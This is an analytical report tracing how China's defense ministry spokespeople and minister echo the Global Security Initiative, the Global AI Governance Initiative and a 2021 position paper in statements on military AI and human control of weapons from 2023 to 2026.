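# How China's defense ministry uses the Global Security Initiative and the Global AI Governance Initiative in its statements on military AI

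## What the two initiatives say about military AI

China's leader, Xi Jinping, proposed the Global Security Initiative to other governments in 2022 and the Global AI Governance Initiative (the AI Governance Initiative) in 2023. The first covers international security broadly, from nuclear weapons to food supplies, and the second covers the governance of artificial intelligence. Very little of either deals with military uses of AI. Spokespeople for China's Ministry of National Defense (the defense ministry) often use phrases similar to those in the initiatives when they talk about military AI. Some of the spokespeople's phrases are older than both initiatives and appear in a position paper that China submitted to an arms control conference in Geneva in December 2021.

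### The defense ministry and its statements

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a small body under Xi, rather than to the defense ministry. The Communist Party and the state each have their own version of the commission. The two have the same members except for a few months after each party congress (Sbragia and Allen, *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*, 2022). The ministry is part of the government, under the State Council, China's cabinet. Erickson (2009) described it as a body created to deal with foreign counterparts, without independent authority.

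In Erickson's day the defense minister was at least a senior member of the commission. In December 2024 the ministry's own website showed a commission of Xi, two vice chairmen and three other officers, none of them the defense minister, according to Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's Ministry of National Defense Websites* (2025). AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that the removal of two generals in August 2026 left only two active members, including Xi. The current minister, Admiral Dong Jun, represents the armed forces abroad. China Military Online's *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart* (2026) describes his meeting in Britain in November 2026.

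The ministry and the commission do overlap in one office that matters for arms control. The commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, which runs relations with foreign militaries and has an arms control section, also appears under the ministry's name. Chinese articles from 2016 described this as "one department with two brands". Sbragia and Allen think the two offices are the same organization, though they call the exact link unclear. If they are right, the officers who handle arms control under the ministry's name also work for the commission.

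The spokespeople belong to the ministry's Information Bureau, called the Information Office in older English usage. *Media Relations in China's Military*, a study of the office, dates it to 2008 and treats it as a press service for the armed forces. Exovera thinks the bureau is most likely close to the propaganda department of the commission's Political Work Department, but could not establish how it coordinates with the foreign ministry. No public record shows how phrases pass from a diplomatic document to a defense spokesperson's notes, so they can be traced only by comparing the wording.

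Wu Qian, who spoke about military AI on 30 November 2023, was still the bureau's director in February 2025, when the ministry released *MND Warns Individuals of the US Side* (2025). The ministry has held monthly press conferences since 27 April 2011, according to Taipei Times (2011). Between conferences, its spokespeople also release answers to questions on current military matters. On 9 June 2025, Jiang Bin, the bureau's deputy director, answered a question about American arms for Taiwan, and Xinhua carried his answer as *MND Warns the DPP Authorities that US Weapons Cannot Save Them* (2025).

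Answers of either kind may appear as bilingual releases in Chinese and English. These can come out quickly. The ministry's *The International Community Must See Through Japan's "Deceptive Diplomacy" and "Victim Portrait"* (2026) appeared on the afternoon of the press conference it reports. Full English transcripts take longer. *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on October 29* (2026) appeared on 13 November, with a note at the top that the English is for reference and the Chinese text prevails. Much never appears in English. Exovera counted 58 new articles on the Chinese site and 18 on the English one in the first half of December 2024, with only five on both.

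The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (the foreign ministry) conducts China's diplomacy and speaks for the country at the United Nations. Its Department of Arms Control keeps a public list of Chinese positions on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The list has seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025, and one of them mentions the military in its title.

### The Global Security Initiative and item 15

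Xi first mentioned the Global Security Initiative in April 2022 at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference in Hainan. For the next ten months it had little content. Chinese diplomats had to allude to it anyway, with only a vague idea of what it contained, according to *When the process matters more than the content*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). An official may therefore mention an initiative because they are expected to, without drawing on its text.

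The text arrived on 21 February 2023, when the foreign minister of the time released it in Beijing, an event the ministry recorded in *Qin Gang Delivers Keynote Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023). *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which the foreign ministry published, consists of six commitments, twenty priorities for cooperation and a list of platforms, among them the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security conference. At the head of the commitments stands the "vision of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" (共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观). Each adjective has its own gloss:

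- Common security means respecting and safeguarding the security of every country.
- Comprehensive security takes in non-traditional threats along with traditional ones.
- Cooperative security comes about through political dialogue and peaceful negotiation.
- Sustainable security depends on resolving conflicts through development.

The other commitments concern sovereignty, the UN Charter, the "legitimate security concerns" of all countries, peaceful settlement of disputes, and security in both traditional and non-traditional domains. Xi introduced the four-part formula in 2014, eight years before he named the Global Security Initiative, so a speaker who uses the formula may be quoting the initiative or repeating a phrase that Chinese officials already used.

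Item 15 of the cooperation priorities covers AI in two sentences. The first calls for stronger international security governance of AI and other emerging technologies and for managing the risks. In the second, China notes that it has issued position papers on military applications and on the ethics of AI, offers to exchange views, and proposes an international mechanism "with broad participation", with frameworks and standards based on extensive consensus. The item sets no rules for military AI. China does not commit here to keeping people in charge of weapons or to refraining from any use of AI, and it does not ask other countries to do so. The word "military" appears only in the mention of the position paper on military applications.

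Item 16 takes a firmer position on outer space. In it, China rejects the weaponization of space and an arms race there, and supports negotiating a legal instrument. The document contains no comparable statement about AI.

Xinhua's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) prints the Chinese and English side by side, and item 15 differs slightly between them. Where the English has "broad participation", the Chinese has the more ambitious 普遍参与, "universal participation". The Chinese also describes the earlier papers simply as papers on AI's military applications and ethical governance, while the English follows the papers' titles and includes the verbs "regulating" and "strengthening".

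The substance is in those papers. China submitted the one on ethics in November 2022 to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers (Wang, *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, 2022). It submitted the paper on military applications to a review conference of the same treaty a year earlier, before either initiative existed. The Concept Paper mentions the military applications paper only in item 15. The AI Governance Initiative does not name it but uses some of the same wording.

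The foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) (the 2021 position paper) has eight headings. Xinhua (2021) reported its submission on 13 December 2021 and quoted the Chinese ambassador for disarmament, Li Song, who called it China's first proposal to regulate the military applications of AI. Under strategic security, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". Under military policy, it asks them never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and it opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Under law and ethics, China wants AI to serve good ends, with the well-being of people "front and center", and expects new weapons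 to comply with international humanitarian law. The strictest wording is under technology, where weapon systems "must be under human control", with efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Humans remain ultimately responsible. The other headings deal with risk, rule-making and cooperation, including the right of all countries to technological progress. The paper also includes the four-part security formula, four months before Xi first mentioned the Global Security Initiative.

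China linked its 2021 position paper to the Global Security Initiative in a July 2022 working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, seven months before the Concept Paper appeared. In the working paper, China (2022) encouraged all countries to implement the initiative, repeated the security formula and invited further discussion of the position paper. The working paper also comes closer than either initiative to explaining human control. According to China, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can use it in a secure and manageable way, can suspend it at any time, and follow the basic principles of humanitarian law.

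### The AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his speech at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published the same day, the foreign ministry presented it as part of China's effort to advance the Global Security Initiative, the Global Development Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative. The spokesperson divided its contents into development, security and governance, and summarized the core components without mentioning military AI.

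The full text, which the ministry posted two days later as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has three opening paragraphs and eleven paragraphs of proposals. Most of the proposals are civilian and cover privacy, discrimination, open-source technology, risk testing, the needs of developing countries and a possible international institution for AI within the UN framework. The preamble doesn't name the Global Security Initiative but uses its formula of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. The formula predates that initiative, so it would be weak evidence of a link on its own, but the spokesperson's remarks confirm the link. Liu and Xu (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, organize China's whole approach to AI security under the four adjectives.

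The Global AI Governance Initiative has one sentence on military AI, at the end of its third proposal, directly after a sentence about terrorists, extremists and organized crime. In it, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" (慎重负责的态度) when they research, develop and apply AI for military purposes. The text does not define major countries, though China is one on any ordinary reading. The sentence is a reduced version of the demand in the 2021 position paper, which called for countries to develop and apply the technology in a prudent and responsible manner, not just to adopt that attitude. The initiative also omits the paper's warning against absolute military advantage and its rule against using AI to start a war, so a spokesperson who mentions either is drawing on another source.

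Human control appears two paragraphs later, in the proposal on testing and risk levels, which makes "R&D entities" (研发主体) responsible for making AI more explainable and predictable and for ensuring "that AI always remains under human control". These entities could include military laboratories, since the clause makes no exception for them. But the duty covers only the people who build AI, not the commanders who use it. The demand that weapons stay under human control comes from the 2021 position paper.

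It is also easy to read too much into the sovereignty clause. It first calls on companies and others that supply AI products and services abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. China then opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, interfere in other countries' internal affairs or jeopardize their sovereignty. Jeopardizing sovereignty could include an attack, but the rest of the list concerns information and political influence. Unlike the 2021 position paper, the clause does not mention territory. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is slightly closer to the older wording because it opposes exploiting "advantages" in AI technology (技术优势) for these ends, while the English text has only "using AI technologies".

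The slogans "people-centered" (以人为本) and "AI for good" (智能向善), later used as a pair, appear separately in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The people-centered approach comes at the start of the proposals, alongside climate change and biodiversity, while "AI for good" begins the paragraph that ends with the sentence on military AI. The 2021 position paper had already put the two ideas together in a passage about weapons, so a defense spokesperson's use of the pair doesn't by itself show that it came from the 2023 initiative.

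The Chinese and English versions of the initiative differ in tone in a couple of places. Where the English has "We call on all countries" to exchange information and cooperate, the Chinese has 我们重申 ("we reiterate"), which presents the passage as a standing position. The English phrase "respect the relevant international laws" is also looser than the Chinese 遵守适用的国际法 ("comply with applicable international law").

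### What legal force the texts have

None of these documents is binding. The Concept Paper is a statement of Chinese policy that China invites others to join and enrich. The AI Governance Initiative introduces its proposals with "we would like to suggest" in English and 我们倡议 ("we propose") in Chinese. Neither sets up inspections or penalties. Submitting them to international bodies, as China (2025) did with the text of the AI Governance Initiative at a UN commission on science and technology, does not make them binding.

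The 2021 position paper has a stronger legal setting because it was written for discussions under the convention, a treaty with binding protocols. But the paper is only one government's contribution to those discussions, and the "must" in its sentence on human control creates no obligation until the parties negotiate a rule. China still treats the paper as its basic text on the subject, and the foreign ministry cited it again in its April 2025 submission to the United Nations. Existing humanitarian law applies to weapons with AI regardless of these papers.

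In the 2022 working paper, China suggested a binding legal instrument modeled on the protocol against blinding lasers. It would prohibit only weapons with all five of these traits: they are lethal, they run without human intervention or control for the whole task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn and expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that an operator can switch off.

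## The defense ministry's statements from 2023 to 2025

On 30 November 2023, six weeks after Xi announced the AI Governance Initiative, a reporter at the defense ministry's monthly press conference asked Wu Qian for China's position on military AI, citing media reports that China and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. China Military Online posted Wu's two-paragraph reply that afternoon. He cited the initiative at the start and repeated one of its sentences almost in full. Most of the rest of his reply is closer to the 2021 position paper.

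### The question and the summit

Xi had met the American president, Joe Biden, near San Francisco two weeks earlier. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* reports that they reached no agreement on AI, but that their governments could at least start a dialogue about it. The article mistakenly places the summit in Los Angeles.

Wu's answer on AI cites Xi's speech at the Belt and Road Forum and doesn't mention the United States, the summit or the reported agreement. He was willing to talk about the summit that day when asked about contacts between the two militaries. He cited the consensus of the two heads of state and said that high-level exchanges would resume, according to CGTN's *China willing to promote sound development of ties between Chinese, U.S. militaries* (2023). The simplest explanation is that the leaders had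 agreed on something he could announce about military contacts and on much less about AI. The reporter also made it easy for him to avoid the reported agreement by asking for China's position and not whether the reports were true.

The newsletter Geopolitechs describes distrust on both sides at the time. Many in China thought that Washington loudly promoted arms control for autonomous weapons while building them itself, and that it might leave any treaty, as it had left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The American side felt that China had no interest in the subject and had not responded positively to an approach. The newsletter gives no source for the approach. If it happened, Wu's answer would be consistent with the lack of a positive response, since he offered to talk with "different parties" and proposed nothing to Washington in particular.

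### Where Wu's phrases come from

The table lists Wu's phrases in the order he used them. It follows the Chinese text, which is fuller than the English release.

| Wu's words | Closest earlier text | What he changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Governance Initiative, by name | Xi's announcement of 18 October 2023 | Praises it as a "strong Chinese voice" (中国强音) |
| Position papers on "regulating" military AI and "strengthening" its ethical governance | Titles of the 2021 and 2022 papers; item 15 of the Concept Paper mentions the same two | Adds that China submitted them to the UN |
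| "Prudent and responsible attitude" (慎重负责的态度) | AI Governance Initiative, third proposal | "Calls on" countries (呼吁) where the initiative has "should" (应该) |
| Opposes using an advantage in AI to harm others' "sovereignty and territorial security" (主权和领土安全) | 2021 position paper, on military policy | Nothing of substance |
| "People-centered" and "AI for good" | 2021 position paper, on law and ethics | Applies them to cooperation with other countries, where the paper applies them to weapons |
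| Avoid "misuse, abuse and even malicious use" of weapon systems (误用、滥用甚至恶用) | 2021 position paper, on law and ethics | Adds "abuse"; omits indiscriminate effects |
| Weapon systems "forever" under human control (永远处于人类控制之下) | 2021 position paper, on technological security | Omits people's ability to suspend the weapon at any time |

The third borrowing is the most certain. Apart from the changed verb, Wu's Chinese wording matches the foreign ministry's text of the initiative character for character, including the phrase "especially major countries". China treats this sentence as the initiative's contribution on military AI. In its April 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China says the 2021 position paper made a systematic set of proposals, then quotes only this sentence from the initiative.

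Wu, or whoever drafted his answer, probably based the sentence about the position papers on their titles, not on item 15 of the Concept Paper, which he doesn't name. Both texts mention a paper on military applications and then one on ethics, but China also submitted the papers in that order, so the two texts may simply describe the same documents. A small difference in the Chinese makes borrowing less likely. Wu included the verbs "regulating" (规范) and "strengthening" (加强), which are in the papers' titles, as a working paper that China (2025) submitted to the weapons convention shows. The clause about the two papers in the Chinese Concept Paper leaves out both verbs.

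The sentence on sovereignty is harder to trace. Compared with the AI Governance Initiative alone, it looks like the two ends of one clause joined together. The initiative's clause starts by opposing the use of advantages in AI technology (利用人工智能技术优势), lists acts involving public opinion and interference, and ends with harm to other countries' sovereignty (危害他国主权). Wu uses the same opening and ending without the list, then adds "and territorial security" (和领土安全). On this reading, he turned a clause mostly about propaganda into one about armed force.

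Every part of Wu's sentence already appears in the 2021 position paper. The English text on the foreign ministry's website opposes using "advantages in AI technology" to undermine the "sovereignty and territorial security" of other countries. The 2023 initiative may well adapt the same sentence, adding the list about public opinion, in which case Wu went back to the older and more military version. His verb for "harm" (危害) does match the initiative, while China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, used a different one (损害) when he presented the position paper in Geneva, according to Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声* (2021). Wu may therefore have drawn on both texts, but the reference to territory must come from somewhere other than the initiative.

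Li's presentation matches Wu's answer in two more ways. Both called "people-centered" and "AI for good" a pair of principles (原则), whereas the initiative separates them, calling the first a "concept" (理念) and the second an "aim" (宗旨). The second match is the word "forever" (永远), which Li used in saying that AI weapons must remain under human control. The initiative uses "always" (始终) and refers to AI in general. Officials use synonyms like these interchangeably, so neither match is strong evidence alone. Together with the territorial clause, they make the 2021 position the more likely source for the second half of Wu's answer.

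Wu made no substantive point that China had not already made to other governments. He also left out the 2021 position paper's points about international humanitarian law, absolute military advantage and starting a war. Press conference answers are short, so the omissions don't show that the ministry had dropped these points.

Wu also did not mention the Global Security Initiative or its four-part security formula, although other Chinese officials had already connected the initiative with AI. In November 2022, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China would carry out the Global Security Initiative and the Global Development Initiative to deal with challenges arising from AI (China Daily, 2022). By the time Wu spoke, Xi had proposed an initiative on AI itself, which was the obvious one to name.

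### Two English versions of one answer

The English release of Wu's answer has two versions. Geopolitechs reproduced the first on the day he spoke, and Guangming Online's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) carried it the next morning. In this version, China wants to ensure "absolute human control" over weapon systems and follows a "human-oriented approach", and the second paper it submitted to the UN concerns "moral governance". China Daily reporter Jiang Chenglong used the same three expressions in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (2023).

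By September 2025, the English text on China Military Online had changed. It still referred to "human control" but no longer included the word "absolute". The approach was now "people-centered" and the governance "ethical", and the initiative appeared under its standard English name, the "Global AI Governance Initiative", instead of "Global Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance". The foreign ministry uses these terms in its English texts. Both versions contain the same grammatical error, "in a constructively manner", so the second is almost certainly a correction of the first and not a new translation. The page still has its original date and time and no note of a change, so it is unclear who made the correction or when.

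Of these changes, the loss of "absolute" affects the meaning most. Wu's Chinese has "forever", which is about how long human control must last, not how complete it must be. An English reader could take "absolute" as a promise that Chinese weapons would do nothing without a person's decision. China had made no such promise, and in its working paper of July 2022 it accepted highly autonomous weapons as long as people could manage and suspend them. The later English no longer overstates the commitment, but it has no equivalent of "forever", and neither version explains what human control requires.

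Both versions also lack "territorial security". In English, Wu opposes using AI advantages only "to undermine the sovereignty of other countries". Anyone reading only the English would therefore miss the clearest sign that the sentence comes from the 2021 position paper, and might trace it to the AI Governance Initiative, which also mentions sovereignty but not territorial security. The verb "undermine" is a weaker sign that the position paper is the source, since the paper's English version uses it, while the initiative's English version uses "jeopardize".

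The translators also toned down the opening, which in Chinese described Xi's initiative as sending out a "strong Chinese voice" leading the global governance of AI. They wrote that the initiative "contributed China's wisdom" to guide that governance.

### Dong Jun's speeches in 2024 and 2025

Spokespeople for China's Ministry of National Defense continued to take questions in 2024 and 2025, at sessions such as the *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28* (2024), so the speeches of the defense minister, Dong Jun, are only part of the ministry's record for these years. His speeches show how the ministry used the Global Security Initiative before foreign audiences, because he spoke at two large security conferences, the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore and the Beijing Xiangshan Forum.

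Dong first appeared at the Shangri-La Dialogue on 2 June 2024, where he spoke about China's approach to global security. CGTN's *Chinese defense minister addresses Shangri-La Dialogue on China's approach to global security* (2024) reports that he named the Global Security Initiative together with the Global Development Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative. He said China was willing to work with other countries to "strengthen security governance in emerging areas", which he listed last, after maritime security cooperation. The article mentions neither AI nor the AI Governance Initiative, but it condenses a long speech into a few paragraphs, so Dong may have spoken about either.

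Chinese military scholars who commented on the speech connected the Global Security Initiative with American alliances. Zhang Chi of the PLA National Defense University told Jiang Chenglong that Dong had offered the initiative as a solution to the region's security concerns, and described it as favoring dialogue over confrontation and partnerships over alliances. He contrasted this with "closed and exclusive" U.S. groupings, such as the security partnership with Britain and Australia. Jiang's *China favors security for all in Asia-Pacific* (2024), the longer of the two reports, does not mention AI.

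Dong went further at the Xiangshan Forum three months later, on 13 September 2024. He said the Chinese military was committed to implementing the Global Security Initiative and willing to build new types of security partnerships with other militaries, advance practical cooperation and "enhance security governance in emerging fields" (Jiang, *All countries must unite for security, says defense minister*, 2024). This presents the initiative as a task for the armed forces as well as a proposal to other governments. The report doesn't say what implementing it would involve and, like the accounts from Singapore, doesn't mention AI.

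"Emerging fields" very probably includes AI. Item 15 of the Concept Paper groups AI with "other emerging technologies", and a vice foreign minister who spoke at the same forum linked the two initiatives directly. In a speech that the foreign ministry published, the official listed the AI Governance Initiative among examples of how the Global Security Initiative had improved governance in emerging areas. The other examples were an earlier Chinese initiative on data security and work on outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions. Dong's reported remarks do not state this link, and their general promise of "security governance" contains no rule about weapons.

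At the next Xiangshan Forum, on 18 September 2025, Dong spoke about the 80th anniversary of victory in the Second World War, the postwar international order and Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *China's defense minister pledges greater efforts to safeguard world peace* (2025). He also called for reforms to the global governance system, but Xinhua's summary, which covers only part of the speech, doesn't mention AI or either initiative.

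None of the reports of Dong's three speeches pairs the Global Security Initiative with a statement about military AI. The initiative appears in general speeches about security, while Wu, answering a question about AI, named only the AI Governance Initiative. Much of this difference comes from the occasions, since Dong was presenting China's whole approach to security to foreign officials and Wu was asked about one technology soon after Xi had made a proposal on it.

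The 2025 forum had a separate session on AI, a dialogue among Chinese and foreign experts. People's Daily quoted four of them, none of whom spoke for the defense ministry. The head of Pakistan's national maritime institute said autonomous decision-making was changing battlefield tactics, and asked for workable rules based on international law and respect for sovereignty. Zheng Yongnian, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, said AI and national defense deserved more attention and discussion.

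## The defense ministry's statements of 2026

Jiang Bin, the deputy director of the ministry's Information Bureau, answered questions about military AI on 11 March, 30 July and 24 September 2026. Each time the reporter asked about the United States. The published versions of his answers never name the Global Security Initiative or the Global AI Governance Initiative, although his March answer contains phrases from the latter. In July he began quoting a speech Xi had given that month.

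### The "Terminator" answer of 11 March

The reporter cited reports that the U.S. Department of War had demanded that American technology companies let the military use AI without restriction, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The first claim probably refers to a dispute that *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026) describes, in which Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government told agencies to phase out the company's products. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* attributes the second claim to the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

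The ministry published Jiang's full answer in Chinese and English. He objected to militarizing AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it "excessively" influence decisions about war, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these could lead to a loss of control and might even make the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* come true.

Most of what followed repeated older language. Jiang used the terms "people-centered" and "AI for good" and opposed harming other countries' "sovereignty and territorial security", as Wu Qian had in 2023 and China had in its 2021 position paper. His verb for "harm" (损害) was the one Ambassador Li Song had used in 2021, not the one Wu had used. Jiang also opposed seeking "absolute military hegemony" (绝对军事霸权), which the ministry's English version translates as "absolute military dominance". The phrase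 seems to combine the position paper's opposition to absolute military advantage with its opposition to pursuing hegemony, both of which Wu had left out.

The end of the answer is closer to the AI Governance Initiative. Jiang said AI should always develop in a direction that favors the progress of human civilization (有利于人类文明进步的方向), and the initiative's first proposal uses the same Chinese words. China had used a slightly different version of the phrase in its April 2025 submission to the UN, so Jiang may have taken it from general official usage.

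The principle that people must lead in military uses of AI (由人主导), which the ministry translates as "human primacy", appears in neither initiative. The principle is loose, because a commander who sets a goal and leaves the choice of targets to a machine could still claim to be leading. The English version of the answer is stricter, because it adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", a clause missing from the Chinese version.

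The English version of Jiang's answer contained a commitment to human control of weapons that the Chinese version lacked. Wu had said much the same in Chinese in 2023, so the policy was not new, but the addition changed what foreign readers saw. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put human control of weapons in its opening sentence, and TRT World also quoted the commitment. In Wu's case, the English version had been weaker than the Chinese on territorial security.

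### Xi's speech and the answer of 30 July

At the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi asked countries to adopt the idea of 以人为本、向上向善, according to a China News Service article that China Military Online republished. The first phrase is the familiar "people-centered". The second, roughly "striving upward and toward the good", replaces 智能向善 ("AI for good"). Xi said this approach should make AI "an important source of power" (重要动力源) for common prosperity and common security.

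He also called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. His phrase "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) also appears in the AI Governance Initiative, and China Military Online used it as the headline for its video of the speech. He criticized countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI (泛化国家安全概念) or place their own security above that of others. None of the passages in the China News Service article mentions weapons or armed forces.

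Thirteen days later, a reporter asked Jiang about some analysts' view that China was rallying developing countries behind a Chinese-led system of rules for military AI to compete with the United States and restrict American research. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, which partly paraphrases his answer, Jiang opposed stretching the concept of national security, "politicizing" and "weaponizing" AI, and setting off a new arms race. The objection to stretching national security came from Xi's speech. China had already raised the concern about an arms race in its 2025 submission to the UN.

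He then cited the speech by name, called it a full and systematic account of China's position on AI, and repeated its central sentence almost verbatim. He also said that China provided "international public goods" in AI and that visiting delegates had seen how the technology improved people's lives. Although the reporter had asked about weapons, most of the answer concerned civilian technology. In Xinhua's report, he did not deny that China was seeking rules to constrain the United States or describe any rule for military AI.

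### The answer of 24 September

The third question was similar to the one in March. American media had reported that U.S. forces were using AI widely in military operations, and the reporter asked Jiang to comment. Sina Finance published his answer as a one-sentence news flash at 16:14. According to the ministry's transcript, *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the press conference ended 12 minutes later.

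Jiang began with Xi's new slogan and ended with Xi's phrase about a source of power for prosperity and security. He made three demands about military AI: people must lead, weapon systems must always remain under human control, and they must operate "within the constraints of international rules" (运行在国际规则约束之中). The first demand repeats his March answer. The wording of the second comes from Xi's speech or the AI Governance Initiative, which both refer to AI in general, but Jiang applied it to weapons. In March, the ministry had published the clause on human control only in English, but this time it was in the Chinese text.

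Sina's flash mentions neither initiative, but this is weaker evidence than the March text because a flash may leave out part of an answer. The flash is also only in Chinese, so it doesn't show how the ministry translated the clause on weapons. Xinhua's report that evening covered the Xiangshan Forum, a hospital ship and Taiwan, but omitted the AI answer.

The flash also contains no criticism of the United States, although the question invited it. Xi was on a state visit there that day, and Jiang told another reporter that China wanted more communication between the two militaries. The visit may explain the milder answer, but at the same press conference Jiang still accused the United States of turning space into a battlefield.

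Jiang mentioned the Global Security Initiative indirectly when, asked about the Xiangshan Forum, he praised China's "four global initiatives". These cover development, security, civilization and global governance, the last of which Xi proposed in 2025. The Global AI Governance Initiative is not one of them. In the same answer, Jiang listed military uses of AI among the forum's topics.

### The army newspaper and Dong Jun's speech

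The phrase about international rules had appeared nine days earlier in PLA Daily (解放军报), the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. In a 15 September commentary on AI and the upcoming Xiangshan Forum, Xie Siqiang, a writer at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that technological progress must stay in human hands and operate "within the effective constraints of international rules" (运行在国际规则的有效约束之中). Jiang's version lacks only the word "effective" and a particle.

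Xie and Jiang used the phrase differently. Xie presented it as something participants at earlier forums had broadly agreed on, after citing two foreign speakers. A vice president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding international mechanism to keep lethal autonomous weapons from escaping human control, and a UNESCO expert had compared the threat from militarized AI to that from nuclear weapons. Jiang used the phrase to make a demand about weapon systems. He, or whoever drafted his answer, may have read Xie's article, but both men could also have drawn on language already in use around the forum. Neither said which rules he meant or whether they should be binding.

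Xie called the AI Governance Initiative a systematic and practical guide for governing the technology. He also kept the old slogan, "people-centered" and "AI for good", two months after Xi used the new one. He listed the initiative first among China's contributions, followed by cooperation through the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS and a proposed world organization for AI. He did not name the Global Security Initiative.

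Defense minister Dong Jun did name the Global Security Initiative when he opened the forum on 16 September. According to Xinhua's summary, he offered to work with other militaries to put the initiative into practice, including through "security governance in emerging fields", which he had also listed in his 2024 speech. The Shanghai outlet Knews reported that by this he meant security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, with risk assessment, shared experience and rule-making. Together, the two reports show Dong presenting talks on AI as part of carrying out the Global Security Initiative. The reports of his speeches in 2024 and 2025 had not mentioned AI.

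Dong promised talks and rule-making, but the reports contain no demand about human control of weapons. In the Knews headline, he urges countries to guard against the military abuse of emerging fields. This fits his call for risk assessment and rules, although the word "abuse" does not appear in his reported remarks. The headline of CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) mentions dialogue instead. Sputnik's *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026) quotes the speech at greater length. In it, Dong warns that emerging risks could spread into security and that governance could fail, but he again sets no limit on weapons.

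Other speakers were more specific. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) reports that Jürg Lauber of the Red Cross told the forum that growing autonomy in weapons made it more urgent to preserve "human judgment and control over the use of force". Pakistan's defense secretary warned that AI was speeding up decisions and that disinformation was damaging public trust before governments could respond.

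### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's latest speech

The table compares Wu's answer of 2023 with Jiang's three. It follows the Chinese texts unless it notes otherwise.

| Answer | Slogan | People must lead | Weapons under human control | Text or speech named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 以人为本, 智能向善 | No | Yes, "forever" | AI Governance Initiative; position papers |
| 11 March 2026 | 以人为本, 智能向善 | Yes | In English only | None |
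| 30 July 2026 | 以人为本, 向上向善 | No | No | Xi's speech of 17 July |
| 24 September 2026 | 以人为本, 向上向善 | Yes | Yes, "always" | None |

The most likely explanation for the change is that spokespeople quote whatever Xi has said most recently about AI. Wu cited the AI Governance Initiative when it was six weeks old, and Jiang cited the July speech when it was less than two weeks old. In March 2026, when the initiative was more than two years old, Jiang used its language without naming it.

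Four answers are a small sample, and the July one is weak evidence because the reporter had asked about the conference where Xi spoke. The September answer is better evidence because Jiang used the speech's slogan and closing phrase even though the question, as Sina reported it, did not refer to the speech. Xie's article shows that the armed forces had not dropped the initiative. A spokesperson answering a question about American forces had less reason to mention it than a writer listing China's diplomatic achievements.

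The change in source made little difference to the policy, since Xi's speech and the initiative have the same wording on human control. However, Jiang's three answers, as published, do not include the initiative's call for a "prudent and responsible attitude", which Wu had quoted. Jiang used nearly the same phrase (慎重、负责的态度) on 30 July about China's arms exports, so a spokesperson who uses these words is not necessarily quoting the initiative.

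### Building AI into China's own forces

On 10 March, the day before Jiang's warning about *The Terminator*, Zhang Xiaogang explained the 2026 defense budget as spokesperson for the military delegation to the National People's Congress. He listed four uses for the extra money, starting with "the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization" (机械化信息化智能化融合发展). Intelligentization is the Chinese military's term for building AI and autonomous systems into its forces. Guo Yuandan of Global Times reported that the word had not appeared among the spending priorities before. Zhang's second priority was to expand new kinds of combat forces and make them ready for real combat.

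The phrase came from the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan, adopted in October 2025. Zhang Junshe, a military expert whom Guo interviewed, said that China had largely completed mechanization, had made important progress in informatization (the introduction of networks and digital systems), and had only just begun intelligentization.

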